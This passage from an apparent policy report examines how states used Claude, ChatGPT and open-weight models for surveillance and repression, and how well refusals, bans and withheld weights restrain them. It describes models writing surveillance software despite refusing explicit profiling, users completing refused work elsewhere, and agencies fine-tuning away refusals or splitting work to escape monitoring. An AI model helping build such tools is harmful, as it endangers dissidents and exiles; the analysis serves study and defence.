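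The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to do the work of a software department. Its main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users. It also built a tool to match phone numbers to names. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but few of their requests for surveillance software. Laboratory tests of refusal have found the same weakness.

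Anthropic caught other Iranian users. One had Claude design parts of a domestic surveillance system that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Another built a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. A third developed spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine of that user's ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently on other parts of the project.

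Working alone with Claude's help, the Malian consultant designed and programmed a larger system, Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, it collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer when people may be meeting in secret.

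Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records. At the consultant's request, the part of Lakana 360 that writes a dossier on any phone number does not require the officer to provide a court order. A model or an investigator could therefore have noticed evidence of illegal purpose in the consultant's instructions, although the programming itself may have looked like ordinary telecoms work.

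The last case concerns a seller of surveillance tools. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which public sources suggest is an Israeli-Singaporean company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and had it estimate each writer's location, social group and political leaning. Claude then wrote briefings in formal Arabic, probably for customers in the Gulf. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake social media accounts.

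| Actor | Type of use | What Claude refused | What Claude did | What the ban achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "stability maintenance" accounts | Mostly running | A weekly report, at first | Named 10 citizens to "control"; wrote daily briefings on dissidents | Removed the tool, but the bureau had written a manual |
| Chinese religious affairs desk | Running | Nothing that Anthropic mentions | Compiled files on religious leaders and private citizens | Removed the tool |
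| Chinese opinion-monitoring contractor | Running | Nothing that Anthropic mentions | Scored and rewrote foreign news for officials | Removed the tool from two groups of accounts |
| Operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria | Running | Covert interrogation; mass production of fake personas | Profiled targets, wrote to them and translated replies | Ended Claude's part; the fate of the recruitment effort is unknown |
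| Two Iranian units | Both | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Wrote surveillance software; analysed tweets | Closed 16 accounts; finished software could still work |
| Malian consultant | Building | Nothing that Anthropic mentions | Designed and programmed Lakana 360 | Ended further work with Claude; the platform stayed in service |
| S2T pilot | Both | Nothing that Anthropic mentions | Sorted social media users; wrote posts for fake personas | Ended the pilot before any known use of its later stages |

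### What a state loses when its account closes

The effect of banning an account depends on how much the agency still needs it. The religious affairs desk, the state security bureau and the opinion-monitoring contractor all needed Claude every day. Banning an office that uses Claude this way can do real damage if the office has let its human analysts go.

A ban may disrupt a state user only temporarily, because the user keeps its instructions and report templates. The bureau's manual contained a prompt for making a model act as an intelligence analyst, and its staff could try it on another model. Anthropic does not report whether the offices it banned found a replacement, so it is unclear how long the briefings stopped.

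By the time of the ban, Lakana 360 ran on local models and no longer depended on Claude. The consultant lost Claude's help with repairs and new features, which may matter later because a system connected to three phone networks will need maintenance, but other models can also write code. Similarly, by the time Anthropic banned a weapons team in northern Yemen, the team had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

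A developer can stop someone from using its model to build a product only by catching them before the product is finished, as Anthropic did with the S2T pilot. Even then, the company probably had other products. Anthropic notes that the pilot closely resembled a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

Refusals and bans are therefore both weak against requests for software. Claude refused when the Iranian units openly asked for profiles of people, but it often agreed to write software for them. A later ban also does less about software, because the units needed to get it only once, whereas they would have had to keep requesting profiles. A model that became better at recognising surveillance software would therefore help most in the cases where a ban achieves least.

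### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI had found a similar case more than a year earlier. Its *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users had ChatGPT fix code and write sales material for a tool they were developing to monitor social media in other countries. According to that material, the tool looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also claimed to have sent findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

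The tool did not appear to run on OpenAI's models. Its code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not tell whether anyone had deployed the tool, and sales material is poor evidence because sellers exaggerate.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more users who wanted help planning surveillance systems. One was preparing project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The other, who was probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither user had ChatGPT carry out the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that either system was ever used.

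Other users linked to Chinese government bodies asked ChatGPT to identify who funded an X account critical of Beijing and who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not name the funders or organisers. OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT refused either request, so the harm in these two cases was limited by what the model could find.

### Whether refused work went ahead

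The best evidence of what happens after a refusal comes from one user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who returned to ChatGPT after it refused a request. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, which was to include negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents.

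At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report followed the original plan closely and named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on several websites alongside memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

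The campaign achieved very little. By late November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. The refusal does not deserve credit for this. Social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user, and the user's unit had also done poorly before. Of the more than 50,000 posts the unit counted on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

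The user's other status reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, which the user called "cyber special operations". One province alone supposedly had 300 people on this work, and teams there had tried running DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines. Officers had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and spread a fake obituary of another dissident, Jie Lijian. The user claimed that some targets had become less active or given up.

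OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and officers writing to their superiors have reason to exaggerate their success. But some of it matches other evidence. Voice of America reported in 2023 that false claims of Jie's death were spreading on the Chinese internet. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a response to the allegations began by denying familiarity with them and questioning their basis.

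In Anthropic's cases, Claude sometimes helped with work it had earlier refused, as with the list of 10 citizens. Claude did not give the Iranian units every profile they asked for, but it still helped them choose opposition accounts to monitor. A group building a platform to manipulate Malaysian elections continued after Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic does not report whether the user in the Syrian operation conducted the interrogations without Claude's help.

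These examples probably make refusals look weaker than they are. An officer who gives up after a refusal leaves no campaign for investigators to find, and investigators have little reason to write up a lone refusal. But the Takaichi campaign shows that a refusal can be a minor inconvenience to a well-staffed agency, particularly when the work needs little technical skill.

### How far to trust the published cases

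Anthropic and OpenAI investigate their own customers, choose which cases to publish and describe how well their safeguards worked. Outsiders cannot read the conversations to check their claims. But both companies have published some embarrassing details, such as Claude's help with the list of 10 citizens, which suggests that they do not report only their successes.

AI companies also have reasons to report some cases over others. OpenAI introduced its October 2025 findings with an argument for "democratic AI" that it had already made in a submission on US government policy. A company that wants US government support against Chinese competitors benefits from reporting Chinese abuses. This incentive makes the published cases a poor guide to which governments misuse AI most, though it does not make them false. OpenAI calls the cases a "limited snapshot" and says they looked like the work of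 individual users, not of whole institutions adopting ChatGPT.

The companies' rules add to the imbalance. Anthropic bars users in China and Iran, so an official there breaks its rules just by opening an account. An agency in a permitted country can have an ordinary contract and ordinary-looking work, so it is much less likely to stand out.

The United Arab Emirates is an exception in Anthropic's report. Anthropic has high confidence that Emirati officials were behind an account used to run about 300 fake influencers and write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The user also compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony.

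Attribution is often uncertain too, especially when investigators have to tell a ministry from its contractors. A developer that wants to impose conditions on a state customer first has to know which state body the customer is.

The largest gap is undetected misuse. The companies know how many accounts they banned but not how many similar accounts they missed, so they cannot calculate the share they catch. A longer list of cases next year could mean that misuse has grown or that detection has improved. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos-class models in these surveillance cases, but Fable 5 was barely available before July, so this is weak evidence that state users avoid these models or that the models' safeguards work better.

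It is also unclear how much harm the surveillance did. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, notes that Anthropic's evidence does not show that any of the reconnaissance led to a physical attack. When an officer asks a model for the route of a march, the developer sees the request but not who was waiting along the route.

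### The Citizen Lab researchers' proposals

In October 2026, Pundyk and two other Citizen Lab researchers analysed Anthropic's cases in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*. They want AI companies to treat repression across borders as a separate threat from domestic surveillance and propaganda, and they base their proposals on the UN Guiding Principles.

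They first ask for more disclosure. They praise the detail in Anthropic's report, but think that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, and that outsiders cannot assess this without standardized reporting. OpenAI also publishes cases, including Chinese ones, but describes them differently from Anthropic. A common format could at least require each company to state how it found an operation, how long it had lasted and what the model had refused.

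The researchers also want companies to warn the communities at risk. Google and Apple already notify users whom state-backed hackers have targeted. This is harder for an AI company because the target is often not a customer, and the company may know little more than a name. A direct warning could also be dangerous, because if an American company wrote to the 10 citizens on the Chinese list, the police might read the message and treat it as evidence of foreign contacts. The researchers propose notifying whole communities instead, in languages and formats that people can understand. For the march in Vancouver, a company could alert the organisers through a local group without contacting anyone in China.

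They propose detecting misuse by looking for combinations of activities instead of obvious words such as "dissident". Social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of personal weaknesses and guesses about political views can each be innocent, but together they suggest an operation against exiles. Such a rule could have flagged the Syrian operation, and perhaps the S2T pilot. It would also flag some human rights investigators, who map networks and locate people for their own reasons, so a person would have to review the results. The rule also depends on the provider seeing a user's requests together, which is difficult when a customer is exempt from data retention.

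Victims have brought civil suits, and police have opened criminal investigations, in cases where digital repression led to physical harm. The researchers therefore ask companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including the evidence of who was responsible, according to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026). Logs that a company deletes after 30 days would be gone long before most trials, so the company's investigators would have to save the relevant ones when they ban an account.

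Those records would contain the same personal details the police had collected about the victims, and a court or government could demand the records for other purposes. The researchers accept that what a company should keep depends on local law and is still disputed. One partial safeguard would be to store the evidence separately from ordinary logs and let only a few investigators access it.

As of 8 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals. Anthropic had said in September that it was using the "stability maintenance" cases to develop new safeguards and train its models. In describing its surveillance cases, Anthropic mentions sharing information with industry partners and authorities, but does not mention warning the people its users had targeted.

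## When a state can run an open-weight model instead

The ban on Lakana 360's builder did not stop the platform, because the platform ran on local models. Other agencies can avoid a developer's control in the same way, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own servers.

A developer loses most of its controls when a state agency runs its own copy of the model. The developer never sees the agency's requests, so its investigators cannot review them. It cannot withdraw access, because the agency's copy works without the developer's permission, and taking the file off the internet does not erase existing copies. The licence may still forbid surveillance, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and then sue a government, either in that government's own courts or in a foreign court that may grant it immunity. The downloaded model includes its trained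 refusals, but the agency can modify the model to remove them.

A company that sells access to an open-weight model, as the Chinese developer Moonshot does with its Kimi K3.1 Pro, can still close an agency's account. But the agency can switch to its own copy of the model at any time.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

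The gap changes with each release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. A gap measured in points can change even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 on a separate Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, when Moonshot launched the model in October. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the top hosted models 11 to 12 points ahead.

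Other testers find gaps of four to seven months. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026.

| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
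| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be somewhat larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for questions that anyone can read. Developers of hosted models may also have stronger models that they have not released.

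### Which repressive work needs the best models

Most of the surveillance work in the published cases doesn't need the newest models. The state users that Anthropic caught between January and July 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its strongest ones. By Raschka's measure, no publicly available model had matched Amazon Ergo's score before Claude Fable 5 came out in June. So the best open-weight models now score at least as well as any model that was publicly available when most of that surveillance took place.

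Even at the time, an agency would have lost little by switching to an open-weight model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February, scored 152.6. That difference is well within the margin of error. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 143.1.

Sorting posts, translating messages and filling in dossiers are repetitive jobs, and a model that does them adequately today will do them just as well next year. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. A police office that scores a few hundred posts every morning has much the same needs.

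Minority languages can be an exception. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that DeepSeek and other large commercial Chinese models work poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. These languages have too few speakers in China to attract much private investment, so the state is paying for models. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages, partly to monitor public opinion. It also wants to apply the technology to countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes.

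Large software projects are more likely to need a frontier model, because a small early error can spoil weeks of later work. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks but about seven months behind in longer exercises on simulated networks. The Malian consultant had no team to correct a weaker model's mistakes, and so probably gained more from a strong model than a ministry with fifty programmers would.

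A state can also combine hosted and open-weight models. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who had Claude write a suite of about 16 electronic-warfare modules, then connected it to a model running on an internal network. A user who divides the work this way, as the Malian consultant also did, can use the hosted model for difficult programming without letting its developer see the daily operation.

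### Security bodies that already run open models

The best-documented adopters are in China. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was helping process data in its "City Brain", a system that combines information from across the city and has a police version. Ryan and colleagues found similar announcements from many local police bureaus that year. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. Fujian's prison authority said it was using DeepSeek to link prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments and to predict their behaviour.

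The Chinese military is buying DeepSeek tools too. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found explicit requests for them in dozens of procurement documents over six months. These are a small share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts.

Announcements and tenders are better evidence of what an agency wants than of what it has working. Cheung and Lau report that most police applications are still pilots, and that officers mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. For the claim about how officers use DeepSeek, they cite a 2024 book, which is weak evidence of current use because it predates this wave of adoption. There is less evidence about Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, though the Chinese status reports that OpenAI read mention local trials of it.

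China is also a poor place to judge how much open weights add to repression, because a police bureau refused service by an American developer can go to a Chinese company instead. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell censorship tools to other organisations, and Chinese law requires online platforms to censor. Mali has no comparable AI industry, so locally run models probably made more difference there. Mali is also the clearest documented case outside China, though there may be others, since a security service that runs its own model has no reason to announce it.

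Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen some users move to open-source models after its safeguards or enforcement caused them too much friction. He gave no figures and did not say whether the users' work suffered after they switched.

### Fine-tuning on a developer's service or at home

A ministry may want to fine-tune a model to write in the format of its police reports, handle a local dialect or stop refusing requests. If it uses a developer's fine-tuning service, it uploads examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The developer can read the examples, test the finished model on requests that the original would have refused, and stop the job if something looks wrong. The developer usually also keeps the finished model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access.

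If the ministry uploaded a thousand old files on people who had complained to the authorities, each listing the measures the police took against them, a reviewer could hardly miss the purpose. A more careful ministry might disguise its examples, so the developer should test the resulting model as well as read the data.

When the ministry runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside can make these checks. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and the developer will probably never learn that it happened.

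An agency with its own servers can choose an open-weight model that already complies. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted few of Andrew Hall's authoritarian scenarios, and Llama 4 Maverick resisted none.

### What a developer can do before release

A developer cannot control a model after publishing it, so it has to build in any protection first. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%, probably because hacking draws heavily on the general programming and reasoning skills that Moonshot was trying to improve.

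Omitting material from the training data would do even less to prevent surveillance. A model compiling a file on a bishop needs to read and translate news, recognise names and summarise. A developer could prevent this only by making the model bad at skills that nearly every customer wants. Writing software to match names to phone numbers likewise requires ordinary knowledge of databases. Even if a developer removed manuals on intercepting phone calls, a state that runs a telephone network could supply its own.

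Breaking into phones and computers takes more specialised knowledge, so leaving attack material out of a model's training data makes more sense there. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. An agency cut off by a spyware vendor could use such a model to build some of its own tools. Training the model without attack material might make that slower and more expensive.

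Researchers are also trying to make refusals survive later training. But a state with its own copy of the model can keep trying to defeat them indefinitely, and the developer cannot repair that copy if the state succeeds. Even a refusal that nobody could remove would apply only to work that the model recognises as repressive, and models often fail to recognise surveillance software as such.

The surest protection is not to publish the weights. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the companies' own services, although both companies have published the weights of other models. If more developers withheld the weights of their best models, states that depend on open weights would fall further behind the frontier. Those states would still have the models they had already downloaded, which are enough for most of the work described above. The US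 government has put little pressure on developers to withhold weights. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What the state still has to supply

A downloaded model needs chips to run on. Raschka's catalogue of models lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory for the text it is processing. A national intelligence service can probably afford that, though export controls may make the chips hard to buy. A county police station may have to settle for a smaller model, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

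The cost rises with the number of people the state wants to watch. Suppose a service read ten short messages a day from each of 25 million phones, at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message. It would read 5 billion tokens a day. Artificial Analysis lists a price of $2 per million tokens for text sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the reading alone would cost $10,000 a day. The cost would differ if the service ran the model on its own machines, and using a cheaper model for the first pass could reduce it. But even a poor government might pay a sum this small.

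Chips are a tighter constraint for China's more ambitious plans. Cheung and Lau describe military tools that run mainly on Huawei processors, and they list limited computing power and a shortage of training chips among the unsolved problems. Chinese military researchers also complain of unpredictable delays and of tests too small to be reliable. Experts at an artillery academy found R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, while a smaller DeepSeek model reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

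Getting the data into usable form may be harder than running the model. Ryan and colleagues point out that recognising a face in the street is much easier than combining that information with other agencies' records and sending officers in time. Each database may have its own format and an owner who doesn't want to share it. In Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai, officials wanted to connect 2,300 video feeds with data from water monitors, door sensors and other devices, and brought in Baidu to build the system. A state with no comparable domestic company has to hire engineers or a foreign contractor.

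It also needs people afterwards to replace failed hardware, install new models and correct the system when its targets change their slang. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 advertisements for content reviewers in China in 2025 and found that employers still wanted people with political judgement. AI handles the first pass, and people decide about satire, coded language and newly forbidden subjects. The most common salary was only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), so keeping human censors is not very expensive either. These employees and contractors can leak, and the tenders used to recruit them can expose a system that no AI developer can see. Much of what outsiders know about DeepSeek in Chinese policing comes from such documents and from the agencies' announcements.

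### What dissidents and small states gain

The features that put a ministry beyond a developer's control also protect its opponents. An exile can draft a leaflet with a small open-weight model on her own laptop, leaving no request in a company's logs for a government to demand. She does not have to prove her identity, and she can use the model in a country that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve. If the model refuses political requests, as some Chinese-developed models do, somebody can train those refusals away too.

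Human rights investigators could benefit similarly. A laboratory that examines spyware could run a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to help it. The laboratory would then not have to send a victim's private files to an AI company.

Open-weight models appeal to small states because they offer independence. A government with its own copy could have kept using it through the US export controls of June 2026. It could also adapt the model to a national language that large developers neglect, and it would not have to give a foreign company its citizens' tax or medical records.

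These benefits are mostly inferred from what open weights allow, and they are much less well documented than police use. They are also unequal, since a dissident with a laptop can write and translate more easily, while a security service with access to phone records can use the same model to watch millions of people. But if a developer stopped publishing its models, the service would keep its existing copies, and the dissident might have no safe hosted model to turn to.

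## Estimating how much the controls restrain a state

A ban can cripple one agency and barely inconvenience another, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how much a developer restrains its state customers. A better estimate combines three quantities: how much of an agency's work runs through the product, how likely the vendor's controls are to stop that work, and how much of the stopped work the agency fails to recover. Multiplying them gives the share of the work that the controls prevent:

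*share prevented = dependence × chance of stopping × share not recovered*

The calculation is crude, and nobody has good values for all three inputs. It is mainly useful for finding which missing fact would change the answer most.

### What each input means

The estimate has to cover specific work over a specific period, such as the files a police office would compile in a year.

*Dependence* is the share of that work that would stop immediately if the product disappeared. It should include work that the agency could later do another way, because the last input already accounts for substitution. The best evidence is what the agency could do before it had the product. The Chinese religious affairs office had replaced teams of analysts with an AI assistant, so its dependence was probably high. The Iranian units depended less on Claude for their central database, Arman. Anthropic reports that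 one unit had Claude build a web interface from Arman's source code, so the underlying system already existed. Dependence on spyware vendors is often high. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports in its spyware market study *Mythical Beasts* that many states buy hacking tools partly because they have limited capacity to make their own.

The *chance of stopping* covers everything the vendor does, from refusing the sale to closing the account. Tests of refusals and published cases both provide evidence about it. When a vendor has two controls, the second acts only on what gets past the first, so their success rates can't simply be added. If a model refuses 20% of an agency's repressive work and monitoring stops 37.5% of the rest, together they stop half, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 gets through. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, so the developer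 should test monitoring on requests that the model accepted.

The *share not recovered* is the fraction of the stopped work that the agency still cannot do by the end of the period, even with another vendor, its own model or new staff. If the agency recovers 70% of that work, the share not recovered is 0.3. This is usually the hardest input to estimate, because a vendor that cuts off a customer can no longer see what the customer does.

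### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A police office does 60% of its monitoring with a hosted AI model. The developer's controls have a 50% chance of stopping that work, and the office would recover 70% of whatever they stopped. Another agency relies on spyware for 90% of its phone surveillance. The spyware vendor has a 10% chance of stopping that surveillance, but the agency would recover only 30% of what it lost.

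| Invented case | Dependence | Chance of stopping | Share not recovered | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Spyware | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.063 |
| Hosted AI, with recovery of 30% instead of 70% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The estimated losses of 9% for hosted AI and 6.3% for spyware are averages over many similar agencies. If each control either works completely or fails, half of the AI customers lose 18% of their work and the rest lose nothing, while one in ten spyware customers loses 63% and the rest lose nothing. A vendor that rarely acts can therefore restrain its customers as much on average as one that often acts, even though most of them lose nothing.

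If the AI customer's recovery falls from 70% to 30%, the effect more than doubles, to 21%, even though the developer's controls are no better.

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the input with the most room to improve matters most. Perfect controls would raise the hosted AI result from 9% to 18%, but a complete lack of substitutes would raise it to 30%. For spyware, a lack of substitutes would raise the result only from 6.3% to 9%, while perfect controls would raise it to 63%. On these figures, a spyware vendor would gain most by improving its own controls. An AI developer's results depend most on what other companies sell or publish, which is harder for it to change.

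The inputs can also affect one another, because a customer that expects a ban may prepare a replacement. If stricter monitoring raised the AI developer's chance of stopping the work to 70%, but also led customers to prepare replacements and recover 80% of that work, the result would fall slightly, to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084.

### When the ban comes late

The table assumes that the control works from the first day. For a later ban, the result should be multiplied by the share of the model-dependent work that remains. If the police office works at a steady pace and the developer bans it three months into a one-year period, three-quarters of the work remains, so the ban prevents about 7% of the year's work instead of 9%.

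Timing matters much more for a contractor building a surveillance platform. If the inputs are the same but the ban comes after the platform is finished, when only maintenance (a tenth of the work) remains, the ban prevents 0.9% of the contractor's work. Even that figure overstates the benefit to the people under surveillance, because the platform keeps running, as Mali's did after Anthropic banned its builder.

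The share of harm prevented can also differ from the share of work prevented. An office that loses a tenth of its capacity will probably drop its least important files first, so harm may fall by less than a tenth. But models sometimes refuse the worst requests and accept the rest, as Claude did when it declined to help with covert interrogations in Syria, and those refusals may prevent a larger share of harm than of work. The estimate also leaves out exposure, which can help victims even when the agency recovers all of its work.

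### How the vendors compare

The three inputs depend largely on where the product runs and who else sells it.

| Vendor | Can it see use? | Can it switch the product off? | Can the customer replace it? | Can the vendor afford to lose the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware company | Partly; it may run the attack servers or have access to logs | Often | Usually, though perhaps with a worse or dearer product | With difficulty, since it has few customers and nearly all are governments |
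| Telecom operator | Formal requests, but not direct access | Rarely; the state can seize equipment and threaten staff | Yes; the state can favour another operator or owner | Seldom, because it may lose its whole business in the country |
| Hosted AI developer | Usually, unless it has agreed not to keep data | Yes, at once | Easily for routine text work, less so for large software projects | Usually, unless the state is also an investor or a host |
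| AI developer with a model at the customer's site | Only what the customer shares | Not if the site is isolated, though it can withhold new versions | It need not, while the installed copy is good enough | Depends on the size of the contract |
| Open-weight developer | No | No | It need not, since it keeps its copy | There may be no paying customer to lose |

Hosting its AI gives a vendor the best combination of visibility and control, but its finances affect whether it uses that control. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) studied how American companies responded when the US government restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, in 2019. The restrictions still allowed some sales, so Huawei's suppliers could choose whether to stay. Bai and Li compared 545 suppliers and similar companies from 2015 to 2023. Suppliers with more alternative customers in Huawei's industry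 were more likely to leave, and those that left were not significantly less profitable than their peers.

The suppliers that left without loss tended to have other buyers, so not every supplier could necessarily have done the same. This suggests that a developer with thousands of business customers can usually afford to drop a police force, while a spyware company may have nowhere else to sell. It is also a reason for a developer not to depend on one government for a large part of its income.

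### "If we do not sell, someone else will"

A refusal leaves the customer no worse off only if a rival is willing to sell a substitute that is as good, as cheap, as quick to arrive and as hard to trace. Vendors and their governments often defend a questionable sale by arguing that a rival would make it anyway, but a refusal still hinders the customer if the rival's product falls short in any of these ways.

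A state that one company refuses can easily find another supplier. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 export deals for facial recognition and related surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5 import deals, of which 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States. Nearly two-thirds of these countries' deals were therefore with exporters elsewhere, so they would still have had many suppliers even if American and Chinese companies had all refused to sell.

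Spyware buyers have plenty of choice too. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) counts more than 500 companies and other entities in over 40 countries, and reports that middlemen have arranged sales that export controls would otherwise have prevented.

A rival supplier can emerge even among companies subject to the same restrictions. Bai and Li found that some American companies started supplying Huawei only after the restrictions were imposed. These companies' return on assets, a measure of profitability, was four to five percentage points higher than their peers'.

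However, none of this proves that a particular refused customer found a replacement. By 2021, three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data had restricted their own sales. IBM restricted sales by type of regime, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments, and Google stopped selling to all governments. China's exports were already skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies before Microsoft announced the earliest of these bans in 2018, so the bans do not explain the pattern. Many of China's customers may never have wanted an American product.

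#### Is the substitute as good?

The arms trade suggests that a state refused by one supplier often can't find an equally good substitute, though governments have for decades defended sales by saying that someone else would sell instead. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) examines what Pakistan and Turkey did when the United States restricted their arms supplies. Pakistan bought more from China, but during the Cold War it got mostly small arms and less advanced equipment. It still values its American F-16 fighters and has made narrow concessions to keep them flying. Turkey bought a Russian air defence system and lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme, but then pressed Washington for more F-16s instead of switching to Russian aircraft.

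Fighter jets need spare parts, trained crews and compatible equipment, which makes it expensive to change suppliers. A police office that uses a model to summarise posts has few such costs. A large surveillance platform is more like the jets, because engineers have to connect it to phone networks and government databases.

#### Is it as quick?

Governments tend to buy surveillance technology during a crisis. Beraja and colleagues found that an autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, although the estimates are imprecise. They found no increase in the years just before or after, and no similar increase in purchases from the United States. A government that has to wait a year for a new supplier may therefore get the technology too late to suppress the protests that prompted the purchase.

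Restricting a state's access to a tool, even temporarily, can help. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* reports that US penalties on spyware companies worked for a time before sanctioned sellers returned. Activists would have benefited from a year in which their phones were harder to infect. A state might need only an afternoon, however, to replace a hosted model for routine work.

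#### Is it as cheap?

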